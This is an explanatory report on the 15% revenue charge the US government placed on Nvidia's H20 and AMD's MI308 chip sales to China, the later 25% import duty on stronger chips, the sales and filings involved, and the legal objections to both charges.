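# The 15% charge on Nvidia and AMD chip sales to China

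## What was agreed in August 2025

In August 2025 Nvidia, the world's leading producer of chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and its American competitor Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China. In return the government gave them export licences for those chips, whose sale to China it had halted in April. President Donald Trump confirmed the deal on 11 August and said he had settled the rate with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

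The Financial Times, which broke the story, described the deal as the first time a US company had shared revenue in exchange for export licences, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA, AMD Make Historic Deal* (2025). Critics immediately objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration followed the 15% arrangement with a 25% charge on stronger AI chips bound for China, which it announced in December 2025 and imposed as an import duty in January 2026.

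### Export licences and the two chips

An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled product to a given foreign buyer. Most goods leave the United States without one. Sellers of products that could strengthen a foreign military, or serve some other use the government wants to prevent, must first apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. BIS writes the rules on which products need a licence for which destinations. It reviews applications with other departments, such as Defense and State, and can approve them, approve them with conditions or refuse them. A licence requirement has the same effect as a ban if BIS refuses every application or leaves them unanswered.

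Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rules rely heavily on technical thresholds, and Nvidia responded by designing chips that came as close to the limits as it could, Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. One of these is the H20, from 2023. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the H20 is a slower version of the H100, once Nvidia's fastest data-centre chip, and the MI308 is AMD's scaled-down chip.

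How weak the H20 is depends on the task. Training builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it, while inference uses the finished model to answer users. Nellis and Freifeld described the H20 as slower at training than the chips Nvidia sells elsewhere, but competitive with some of them at inference, which was fast becoming the biggest part of the AI chip market. The H20 has low raw computing power, but it exchanges data with memory and neighbouring chips at high speed, which is useful for joining many chips into one large machine. Chinese demand was strong in early 2025, when Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's parent, ByteDance, were increasing their H20 orders as interest grew in the low-cost models of the Chinese start-up DeepSeek.

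### The April halt and the July reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) told investors in a regulatory filing that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. These were the features that Nvidia had left strong. The Commerce Department said on 15 April that the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308.

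Nellis and Freifeld quoted the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which argued that Tencent had put H20s into a site where a large model was trained. The institute said this very likely broke the existing limits on chips for supercomputers.

Both companies now held chips that they had made for China and could not sell there. Nvidia first warned of $5.5 billion in charges for inventory and purchase commitments, but reported a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April (Nvidia, 2025). AMD booked about $800 million of similar charges in the quarter that ended on 28 June, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to the securities regulator. Without those charges, AMD would have made an operating profit instead of an operating loss of $134 million.

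The administration changed course in mid-July. Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it that licences would follow. AMD said that it also expected to resume sales. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein noted that an assurance was not quite the same as a licence but "seems close enough", according to *NVIDIA's H20 green light may spark billions in recovered China sales* (2025). But more than three weeks passed before the first licences were issued, and by then the companies faced a 15% charge on the sales.

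Officials gave several reasons for the July decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 "a negotiating chip" in the trade talks, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, stressed that the chip was not Nvidia's best product. In press reports, none of these explanations involved a payment by the companies.

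### From the White House meeting to the confirmation

Huang met Trump at the White House on Wednesday 6 August, and the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences on Friday 8 August, according to *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025), which took the sequence from the Financial Times. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's chip deal sets new pay-to-play precedent for U.S. exporters* dates the visit to 8 August. The earlier date is more likely right, since the New York Times also put two days between the visit and the licences.

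AMD's licence approvals are harder to date. The Financial Times reported that the government approved them at the same time as Nvidia's. According to *Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China AI chip sales to US* by Lowenkron, Sasso and King, AMD said on Monday 11 August that its initial applications had been approved. That is consistent with the Financial Times account, but AMD did not say which day the approval came.

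The payment became public on Sunday 10 August, when the Financial Times reported that the companies had accepted it as a condition of their licences. Bloomberg and the New York Times also reported it that day, and all three relied on anonymous sources. A US official then confirmed the 15% figure to Reuters, Freifeld wrote in *US to take cut of Nvidia, AMD chip sales to China*. Nvidia said only that it follows the rules the government sets.

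Trump described the negotiation the next morning, at a news conference mostly about policing in Washington. A reporter asked about his decision to let "advanced" chips go to China for "15 percent of the profits". Trump objected to the word "advanced" but not to "profits". According to the rush transcript published as CNN's *Trump Deploys National Guard to D.C* (2025), he said he had told Huang that he wanted 20% if he was going to approve the sales, Huang had asked whether he would make it 15%, and they had agreed on that. He insisted that the money was for the country and not for himself.

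Trump said he had told Huang to "pay us as a country something, because I'm giving you a release". He compared the export control to a restrictive covenant, best known in property law as a binding promise that limits what an owner may do with a piece of land. Whoever benefits from such a promise can agree to give it up for money, and Trump treated the export control in much the same way. Whether the government may give up an export control for money is a large part of the legal dispute that followed.

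Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, already made a chip that did the same thing. "Old" is fair, since Nvidia had by then moved on to a much more powerful generation called Blackwell. "Obsolete" is harder to defend:

- In April the H20 was the most advanced chip that Nvidia could sell in China, and Trump's own administration had thought it capable enough to stop the sales.
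- The investment bank Morgan Stanley reckoned that Chinese alternatives such as Huawei's met only 20% to 30% of domestic demand, according to Lowenkron, Sasso and King.
- A group of security experts, some of whom had served in the first Trump administration, had written to Lutnick that the H20 was "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities". They pointed to its strength at inference, as RCR Wireless' *US government to take 15% cut of AI chip sales to China* reported.

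Trump himself allowed that the chip "still has a market".

Trump said that he had released Nvidia "only from the H20". But he expected Huang to come back about Blackwell, and he could imagine a deal on a version with 30% to 50% taken off. His answer covered only Nvidia, but White House officials confirmed that the deal also applied to AMD, according to the Inquirer.

### Known and unknown terms

The 15% rate, the two chips covered and the use of revenue as the base were reasonably firm by the end of August. The choice of base affects how much the seller owes. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $50 to make and deliver, a 15% share of revenue is $15, or 30% of the seller's profit, while a 15% share of profit would be $7.50. A charge on revenue is also owed on sales that make no profit. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, confirmed the revenue base for the H20 on 27 August, when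 she told investors that officials expected 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, according to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

The legal form was much less clear. Kress said that the government had not published a regulation codifying the requirement, and that officials had "expressed an expectation" of payment. That is an odd way to describe a duty written into a licence that the company already holds. The Financial Times, however, had reported that the companies agreed to pay as a condition of getting the licences. Both can be true if the condition was oral or informal, but the public had no document to check.

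White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said on 12 August that the legality and mechanics of the arrangement were "still being ironed out" by the Commerce Department, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trump's Export Deals With Nvidia, AMD Could Expand to Other Firms* (2025). The department had started issuing licences four days earlier. Leavitt also said that the model might spread to other companies.

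It was not public which office would receive the money from the charge, whether the companies would owe it when they shipped a chip or when the customer paid, or what would happen to a licence if a company did not pay. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA, AMD to Hand Over 15% of China AI Revenue to US* cites a Financial Times report that the administration had not decided how to use the money.

### How much money was at stake

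The firmest numbers come from Nvidia. In the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement took effect and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Without the requirement, it would have sold about $7.1 billion, and 15% of that is roughly $1.1 billion. This counts every H20 as a sale to China, which is close enough because Nvidia designed the chip primarily for that market. The quarter does not appear to have been unusual, because Nvidia expected to lose about $8.0 billion of H20 sales in the next one.

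Estimates for a full year vary a good deal, partly because they cover different things.

| What the estimate covers | Who made it | Sales | 15% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, quarter to 27 April 2025, without the ban | Nvidia | $7.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| H20, sales lost in the following quarter | Nvidia | $8.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
| AMD, 2025, if the restrictions ended | Morgan Stanley | $3–5 billion | $0.45–0.75 billion |
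| Both companies, one year, from past sales | New York Times | about $13 billion (implied) | up to $2 billion |

At the rate of Nvidia's two quarters, the charge would raise more than $4 billion a year from the H20 alone. That is about double what the New York Times expected from both companies, most likely because the newspaper worked from past sales, while Nvidia's figures reflect the jump in Chinese orders in early 2025. Nvidia's sales of all products in China were $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and 15% of that would be about $2.6 billion. *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (Oelofse, 2025) gives a higher projection, of more than $25 billion in combined sales, but without identifying who made it, so the projection deserves little weight.

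The $800 million often cited for AMD is the charge it took on its MI308 stock and related commitments, not the sales it expected in China. Applying the 15% rate to that figure gives $120 million, far below the range based on Morgan Stanley's estimate.

All the annual figures are too high for 2025, because the first licences came only in August. They also depend on the assumption that sales would recover. Both companies had said they would need time to restart production of their China chips, and Chinese officials were growing hostile to the H20, which they suspected of containing hidden means of remote access, though Nvidia denied this. By 27 August some of Nvidia's Chinese customers had licences, but the company had not shipped any H20s under them.

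## What AMD and Nvidia said, sold and paid, and the 25% charge that followed

AMD said little about the 15% arrangement when it became public. On 5 August 2025, days before the first licences, it declined to forecast MI308 sales in China because its applications were still under review, and its shares fell about 5% after hours, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. AMD confirmed its first approvals on 11 August but did not publicly discuss the payment.

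The licences brought no immediate sales. AMD (2025) reported no revenue from MI308 shipments to China in the quarter that ended on 27 September and left them out of its forecast for the next quarter.

### AMD's one large shipment

On 4 December Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told a conference in San Francisco that the company had licences for some MI308s and was prepared to pay the government 15% if it shipped them, according to Cherney, Nellis and Pan, in *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax*. AMD had not said as much in its filings. The reporters called the payment a "tax", which is awkward for the administration because the Constitution bans taxes on exports, but they were paraphrasing Su and the word may be theirs rather than hers.

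AMD (2026) announced on 3 February that it had sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the quarter that ended on 27 December. Su still described shipments as a possibility on 4 December, and AMD later dated the first ones to the end of its fiscal year, so most of the chips probably shipped in about the last three weeks of the quarter.

These sales made up less than 4% of AMD's $10.3 billion in revenue for the quarter. They were also a poor guide to current Chinese demand, because the orders dated from "very early in 2025", Su told analysts, according to the AlphaStreet transcript of the February call. That was before the April halt and well before the 15% arrangement. Su described the fourth-quarter sales as non-recurring. AMD expected about $100 million more in the first quarter of 2026 but did not forecast any after that because, Su said, the situation in China was "dynamic".

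Once AMD could ship some of the chips, it also reversed about $360 million of the $800 million charge from the April halt, leaving a net charge of about $440 million for 2025. Jean Hu, its chief financial officer, said the reversal covered chips sold in the fourth quarter and those due to ship in the first.

AMD's accounts for the quarter are consistent with a payment to the government but do not identify one. To show its results without China, AMD took $430 million out of its gross profit. The reversal made up $360 million of this, so the MI308 sales contributed about $70 million. On revenue of $390 million, that implies costs of about $320 million and a gross margin of 18%, against about 55% for the rest of the company. A 15% charge on that revenue would have been $58.5 million and could be part of those costs, but AMD may also have spent the full amount on making the chips. The company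 did not break the costs down.

In May 2026 AMD (2026) gave no MI308 figure for the first quarter and no China figure in its outlook for the second. Its AI chip sales had slipped from the previous quarter because Chinese customers bought less, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD posts record first quarter results*. That fits AMD's forecast of a drop from $390 million to about $100 million.

### What AMD's filings record about the 15%

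In their annual and quarterly reports, US companies must warn investors about significant risks. AMD described the 15% arrangement in these warnings, and its wording hardly changed over nine months.

In November 2025 AMD, using the same phrase as Kress had in August, said that US officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue from licensed MI308 sales to China but had not published a regulation. AMD warned that any request for a share of revenue "could subject us to litigation, increase our costs and harm our competitive position" and would also help competitors that had no such arrangement. It repeated all of this in its annual report in February 2026 and its quarterly report in August 2026.

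AMD does not report any payment or mention an agreement in these passages, although Trump had announced one and Su had said that AMD was prepared to pay. The wording is oddly tentative, given that AMD had booked $390 million of MI308 revenue by February but still described "any request" for a percentage as something that could cause trouble in future.

This has at least two possible explanations. The government may never have sent AMD a formal demand, so the company had only an expectation to report. Or AMD may have paid, and its lawyers kept a sentence they had already cleared. Securities law gives some support to the first explanation, because US courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had come true. But a payment of $58.5 million would be small for AMD, and the company might not have thought it worth a separate disclosure.

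If Chinese customers accepted a price increase that covered the whole charge, AMD's costs would rise, as it warned, but its profit on each chip would not fall. Its warning about its competitive position suggests that it did not expect to pass on the charge so easily. Chinese chipmakers do not pay the charge, and a higher price for the MI308 would make their products more attractive.

### Nvidia sold far fewer H20s than it had hoped

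In its August 2025 quarterly report, Nvidia described the arrangement in similar terms to AMD and gave the same warnings about litigation, costs and competitors. However, Nvidia wrote that officials expected the government to receive "15% or more" of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, whereas AMD wrote only "15%".

Nvidia had much more at stake. On its August earnings call, Kress said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter ending 26 October if geopolitical problems eased. The 15% charge on those sales would have been $300 million to $750 million. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s that quarter. Kress told investors in November that large orders had not come, which she blamed on geopolitics and growing competition in China.

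In the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of its earlier charge. The 15% arrangement covered only licensed sales to China, so Nvidia would owe nothing on that sale.

The table applies the 15% rate to the sales the companies reported or forecast. The last column shows what each company would owe, since neither company's sales figures show that it paid the charge.

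| Chip and period | Sales | 15% that would be owed |
|---|---|---|
| MI308, quarter to 27 September 2025 | none | none |
| H20, quarter to 26 October 2025 | about $50 million | $7.5 million |
| MI308, quarter to 27 December 2025 | about $390 million | $58.5 million |
| MI308, first quarter of 2026 (forecast) | about $100 million | $15 million |

The total is about $81 million, assuming all the H20 sales in the table were licensed sales to China. The New York Times had expected up to $2 billion a year. AMD accounts for about nine-tenths of the total, though it is by far the smaller company in this market.

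### Beijing's part in the weak sales

An American export licence did not guarantee sales in China. AMD told investors in November that its MI308 sales also depended on customer demand and China's import rules. During the second half of 2025, the Chinese government was discouraging purchases of American AI chips.

The public pressure started with the H20 on 31 July 2025, about a week before the first licences, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to carry location tracking, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no such "backdoors".

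The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20, but its concern had some basis, because American lawmakers were proposing to make tracking compulsory. A Chinese company that built a data centre around the H20 also had to consider that Washington had stopped sales of the chip in April and could do so again.

Bloomberg reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, particularly for government and national security work. Later that month, according to press reports, Nvidia told some suppliers to suspend work on the chip. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had said in July that the United States was not selling China its best chips, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. His remarks probably added to official Chinese opposition to the H20. The Financial Times reported that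 some Chinese officials found them insulting.

The Chinese government also issued guidance requiring new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, Cherney and colleagues reported. Such a rule would exclude the H20 and MI308 even if Beijing considered them secure. It also gives Chinese chipmakers a protected group of customers while they try to catch up.

None of this amounted to a complete ban, since AMD delivered $390 million of MI308s in December. But those orders were placed before the trouble began, and customers may have been freer to accept old orders than to place new ones. It is hard to know how much the 15% charge itself reduced sales. The collapse in H20 orders looks too large for the charge to explain, particularly when Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy.

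In its August 2026 report, AMD wrote that it still did not know whether China would allow any imports of its MI325, a stronger chip that the US government had licensed for some Chinese customers in February. It also warned investors about two new Chinese regulations, Decrees No. 834 and No. 835, which widen the authorities' powers to act against foreign companies that help carry out other countries' export controls. AMD could therefore face penalties in China for complying with the conditions of its US licences.

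### How the 25% charge works

On 8 December 2025, four days after Su's remarks, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that 25% would go to the United States. The same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

The administration turned the charge into an import duty, so chips bound for China first had to enter the United States. Trump's post had sounded like a larger version of the August arrangement.

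The process has four steps:

1. The seller applies to BIS for an export licence. In January 2026 BIS changed its policy on chips of this class, so that it would consider applications for China case by case instead of normally refusing them.
2. The chips travel from Taiwan, where the contract manufacturer TSMC makes them, to the United States for testing. This is compulsory. AMD wrote in its August 2026 report that the terms of its licences require every MI325 bound for China to undergo an inspection in the United States first.
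3. The importer owes a 25% duty when the chips enter the country. Trump imposed it by proclamation on 14 January 2026, and it took effect the next day. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.
4. After the inspection, the seller exports the chips to the licensed customer in China.

A chip shipped straight from Taiwan to China would never enter the United States, so it would owe no import duty. Inspecting the chips in the United States lets the government both check that they match the licence and charge the tariff. Routing them this way may or may not avoid the legal problems of the 15% arrangement.

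The proclamation imposes the duty on chips within narrow bands of computing performance and memory bandwidth, whatever their destination. But it exempts chips for American data centres, research and development in the United States, start-ups and public-sector use, among other purposes. American data centres are the obvious domestic market for such chips, so the duty falls mainly on those bound for China.

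The switch from a share of revenue to an import duty changed the amount on which the charge is calculated, as well as the rate. Customs officials normally assess a duty on the declared value of the goods at entry, which may differ from the price the final customer pays. If a chip that sells for $100 in China enters at a declared value of $100, the duty is $25. If the seller instead brings it in at an internal company price of $60, the duty is $15, the same amount that the August arrangement would have taken. How close the charge comes to the 25% share that Trump announced therefore depends on how the companies value their imports.

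The duty is due when a chip enters the United States, before it reaches Chinese customs. In August 2026 AMD did not know whether China would admit the MI325, so it had good reason to find out before bringing a large shipment to the United States.

### Receipts, and the status of the older chips

There is not enough public information to give a firm total for either charge. If the companies paid in full, the 15% arrangement would have produced about $81 million on the sales in the table. Even a rough estimate is difficult for the 25% charge. In February 2026, Nvidia told investors it had not yet earned any revenue from H200s under the new licences. In its August report, AMD describes the duty on the MI325 as a cost that will apply to any chips it ships, but gives no figures for sales or duty paid.

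The same report is the best evidence on whether the 15% arrangement survived. AMD discusses the 15% charge that officials expected on the MI308 and the 25% tariff on the MI325 in one paragraph, so the newer charge had apparently not replaced the older one. A year after the August deal, the government had not published a regulation on the 15%, and AMD did not report that officials had withdrawn their expectation.

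However, the White House fact sheet accompanying the January proclamation listed the MI308, along with the H200, as an example of a chip subject to the 25% duty. If that were right, AMD could owe both charges on the same chip. AMD's account probably deserves more weight, because the company would have to pay the duty and is legally accountable for what it tells investors. It is less clear which charges apply to the H20, but this matters less because Nvidia was by then hoping to sell the H200 in China under license instead.

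## Whether the charge is legal

Critics have raised three main legal objections to the 15% arrangement: the export control statute bars fees on licence applications, only Congress can create taxes, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Any one of them could defeat the charge. No court appears to have ruled on them for either the 15% arrangement or the 25% charge.

### The ban on licence fees

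ECRA, the 2018 statute under which BIS licenses exports, has one sentence on fees, which forbids the government to charge one "in connection with" submitting, processing or considering an application for a licence or other authorisation (section 4815(c) of the U.S. Code). It makes no exception for national security or for companies willing to pay.

A court would have to decide whether a share of sales is a "fee", and whether the government charged it "in connection with" an application. Vivian Dong, a former litigator who works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argued in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that the answer to both is yes, because the companies pay on the sales that the licences authorise. The timing supports her view, since BIS began issuing the licences two days after Huang met Trump.

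The government's best answer is to read the sentence narrowly. It covers submitting, processing and considering an application, but does not mention using a licence that BIS has already granted. A company that received a licence and sold nothing would owe nothing, so the 15% does not look like an application fee. A BIS official also said that the licences do not explicitly make the payment a condition, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*. Government lawyers could therefore present the payment as a separate agreement.

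But this reading would leave the ban with little effect. BIS could process every application for free and then demand a share of the sales, which would usually be worth far more than a filing fee. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found no court decisions interpreting the ban, so it is hard to predict which reading a court would accept.

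ECRA also shields BIS from suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging federal agencies. Dong argues that courts can still stop an agency that plainly exceeds its powers and violates a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The plaintiffs in two earlier challenges to BIS's authority could not name such a prohibition, but someone challenging the 15% charge could name section 4815(c). Because the violation has to be plain, the narrow reading might be enough for the government even if it is not the best one.

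### The power to tax

The Constitution gives Congress the power to collect "Taxes, Duties, Imposts and Excises". An agency can charge for a service if a statute allows it, but it cannot raise money for the government in general. Dong relies on *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, a 1974 case about a regulator's charges on cable companies. The Supreme Court read a general statute on agency fees as letting agencies recover the cost of specific services, but not raise revenue more broadly.

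The 15% charge has no visible link to BIS's costs. On AMD's $390 million of MI308 sales, it would be $58.5 million. If AMD had sold the same chips at twice the price, the charge would have doubled without any extra work for BIS. Trump's remark that Huang should "pay us as a country something" also suggests the aim was revenue. Derek Scissors of the conservative American Enterprise Institute told Fortune (2025) that a 15% share of sales revenue was about as standard as a tax can be.

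*National Cable Television* interpreted one statute, so it does not settle the matter by itself. But the government would need a statute that authorises the 15% charge, and officials do not appear to have publicly named one. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked them to identify the statute in August 2025, Export Compliance Daily reported.

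On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court made the charge harder to defend. It held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump had used to impose worldwide tariffs, does not authorise tariffs. The case was about imports, but it suggests that courts will be reluctant to find a power to raise revenue in a statute that only gives the president broad control over trade. ECRA is an even weaker basis for the charge, because it expressly bans fees.

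The ruling is less of a threat to the 25% charge. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court contrasted the emergency law with Section 232, which it said does "authorize duties". The Court's comment leaves open whether Section 232 covers this particular duty.

### The Export Clause

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". Congress could repeal ECRA's fee ban or authorise a new tax, but not one on exports.

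The clause was deliberately broad. In 1787 the Southern states did most of the exporting and feared that Congress would tax their crops, partly to attack slavery. The historian Joseph Thorndike said in Tax Notes' *The Nvidia Deal and Taxing Exports* that the delegates considered banning taxes on only some exports and decided against it.

In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government could not tax the premiums IBM paid to foreign insurers to cover American-made products it shipped abroad. The Court read the Export Clause to forbid any federal tax on goods in export transit, even one that does not single out exports. Congress can still tax goods before their export begins, as long as it does not tax them because they are going abroad.

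Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), the government defended a harbour maintenance tax of 0.125% of cargo value with a different argument, that it was a user fee. The clause allows user fees, which are payments for government services. But the Supreme Court held that such a fee must "fairly match" the exporter's use of the service, and cargo value is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a port. The ship's size and time in port are more relevant.

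The Court contrasted the harbour tax with a charge it had upheld in 1876, a 25-cent stamp for each package of tobacco meant for export. The stamp cost the same whatever the package's size or value, and it paid for a system to prevent fraud. The government also cited a case in which the Court had accepted a 1.5% fee on awards from a claims tribunal. The Court answered that the case involved a different part of the Constitution and that the Export Clause is stricter.

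The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit applied these rules in *Trafigura Trading LLC v. United States* (2022), a case about a tax of eight or nine cents a barrel on crude oil, which went into a fund for cleaning up oil spills. As Dong summarises the test, a court asks whether the charge depends on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely the charge matches a government service. Trafigura won a refund of more than $4 million.

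The 15% arrangement does badly on both questions. The charge is a percentage of the sale price, and its rate is 120 times that of the harbour tax. It also doesn't correspond to any service, because the work of reviewing a licence depends on things like the buyer and the chip's capabilities, not on the price. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University who has studied the clause, told Fortune that he did not see how anyone could call the charge a user fee.

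*Trafigura* is a fairly weak precedent. The court split two to one, and one judge in the majority agreed only with the result, according to the accounting firm LaPorte (2022). Morgan Lewis' *Successful Oil Excise Tax Challenge Leads to Opportunities and Uncertainty for Exporters* (2022) explained that the government did not appeal but said it would defend the oil tax in other circuits. However, *U.S. Shoe* binds every lower court and leads to the same answer.

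### How the government could defend the 15%

Clark Packard, a trade researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason (*Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales*) that the arrangement was likely legal if one set aside the "serious separation of powers issue". He gave several reasons, which vary widely in strength.

One was *William Peck Co v. Lowe*, a 1918 case in which the Supreme Court let the government tax an exporter's income. But that was a general tax on net income from any source. A reply to Packard published by the Cato Institute pointed out that the 15% charge singles out the export revenue of two companies.

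Packard also noted that the clause limits Congress, whereas the president imposed this charge. That distinction does little to support the charge's legality, because the president has no taxing power of his own. Congress would have to give it to him, and it cannot give him the power to tax exports because it lacks that power itself.

His point about geography is much stronger. The clause protects articles exported "from any State", but TSMC makes the H20 and MI308 mostly in Taiwan, and a chip shipped straight from there to China never passes through an American state. Dong accepts that some cases suggest the clause covers only goods shipped from US soil, though the Supreme Court has not directly decided this. A challenger would have to argue that an American company's sale under an American licence is enough for the clause to apply, which is hard to reconcile with the text.

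However, the Taiwan defence works only against the Export Clause. ECRA's ban on licence fees also covers reexports and transfers within foreign countries. The ban is therefore probably the best legal argument against the August arrangement, although the Constitution has received more attention.

The government could also argue that the companies agreed to pay. Nobody has a right to an export licence, and the government could have kept the sales ban. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told Fortune that in economic terms a ban is like a tax of "infinity percent", so a 15% levy is less extreme. Nvidia and AMD presumably thought they were better off paying than not selling.

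But a power to refuse permission does not necessarily include a power to sell it. ECRA lets BIS refuse a licence but forbids it to charge for an application. Similarly, the Constitution lets Congress ban an export but not tax it. The Cato Institute argued in its reply that if consent were enough to make a charge legal, the government could demand extra taxes in return for military or police protection. As the Tax Policy Center noted, it is also doubtful that the payment was voluntary if the companies could not get licences without it. If it were a gift, they could stop paying and keep their licences, but no official has publicly said they could.

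Judges are reluctant to second-guess the government on national security, and would probably not overrule BIS on whether the H20 is safe to sell to China. But the legal challenge is to the payment, and a 15% charge does not make the chip any less useful to the Chinese military. Export Compliance Daily reported that some career BIS employees, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the media. The government would therefore struggle to present it as the agency's expert judgement. Dong adds that ECRA does not stop courts from hearing constitutional claims.

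### Whether an import duty solves the problem

Heise's *AI Chips for China*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the administration turned the 25% charge into an import duty, apparently because of the Export Clause. The change gives the charge a statutory basis that the 15% arrangement lacks. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the president's power under Section 232 to "adjust the imports" of a product includes charging money.

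This duty does not seem to be aimed at imports. The Commerce Department found that the United States depended too heavily on foreign chips, but the duty falls mainly on chips for China, which there would be no obvious reason to bring into the country if testing there were not compulsory. The Congressional Research Service wrote that a court might see the government as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", whereas Section 232 allows it to impose tariffs to adjust imports.

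It also said defenders could argue that some chips for domestic use might still owe the duty, and that companies could avoid it by making their China-bound chips in the United States, which would reduce dependence on foreign factories. The manufacturing argument is reasonable in principle. But Reason reported that TSMC's Arizona plant made only the newest Nvidia and AMD models when the 15% arrangement began, and Nvidia's newest chips were not allowed into China.

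The duty also ties the payment less directly to the licence. Customs collects the duty, and the BIS rule on licences does not mention it. Dong considers this only a change of form, with the government still collecting a licence fee but in a different place. BIS issued its rule the day after Trump signed the proclamation, which supports her view. The words "in connection with" may also be broad enough to cover a charge under a different statute.

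The redesign could weaken the government's case under the Export Clause. An H200 bound for China must now enter and leave the United States, which removes most of the Taiwan defence. Challengers can also cite *Thames & Mersey* (1915), in which the Supreme Court struck down a tax on marine insurance for exports. The tax did not fall on the goods, but the Court found that insurance was so integral to exporting that taxing it amounted to taxing exports. A compulsory stop in the United States is arguably even more integral, because the seller cannot lawfully send the chip to China without it.

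The government would argue that the duty is due when the chips arrive, before any export begins. The Court has allowed ordinary taxes on goods at that stage, but not taxes that apply "because of their exportation or intended exportation". The export tax argument therefore looks strong if only sellers to China pay the duty, and weaker if anyone importing these chips for domestic use pays it too.

### Who could sue

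To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the challenged act caused and that a court can remedy. Nvidia and AMD would have standing to challenge any charge they paid, but they have little reason to sue. Under the 15% arrangement, AMD would keep $331.5 million of its $390 million in MI308 revenue. If it sued and won, the government could refuse further licences, and AMD would lose the sales.

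Ordinary importers, by contrast, can usually keep importing if they win. Learning Resources, the toy company in the emergency tariffs case, sued again with other small businesses in July 2026 over tariffs that Trump had imposed under another law, Fortune (2026) reported. Nvidia or AMD could still pay now and seek a refund later, as IBM, U.S. Shoe and Trafigura did.

Dong argues that many others could sue. The table lists her main candidates, with the biggest practical or legal difficulty for each.

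| Possible plaintiff | Claimed injury | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Cambricon and other chip sellers in China | Sales lost to Nvidia and AMD | Proving that the licences depended on the payment |
| Cloud companies such as Oracle | Chinese customers buy chips instead of renting computing power | Showing that customers would leave |
| American AI companies | Stronger Chinese competitors | Many steps between a chip sale and lost business |
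| Other Nvidia customers, and companies that share TSMC's factories | Higher prices or delays | Low sales to China so far |
| Chinese buyers of the chips | Higher prices because of the charge | Little interest in suing |
| California and other states | Less tax from the companies' profits | The extra sales may raise those profits |

Most of these claims depend on the idea that the government would not have issued the licences without the payment. Trump's remarks support this, but in July 2025, weeks before anyone reported a payment, the administration assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences. The government could therefore argue that it would have approved the sales anyway.

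Competitors who challenge the charge would also need the court to cancel the licences. If it struck down only the charge, Nvidia could sell more cheaply, and Huawei would be worse off.

For Chinese buyers and American states, the remedy would better fit the injury, because the charge itself costs them money. California taxes corporate profits at 8.84%. If a tenth of AMD's profits were taxable there, a $58.5 million charge would cost the state about $500,000. That is a small amount, but courts have accepted specific losses of tax revenue as an injury. The government would reply that without the arrangement AMD would have had no MI308 sales to tax. Shareholders, whom Tax Notes also suggested as plaintiffs, would face the same reply.

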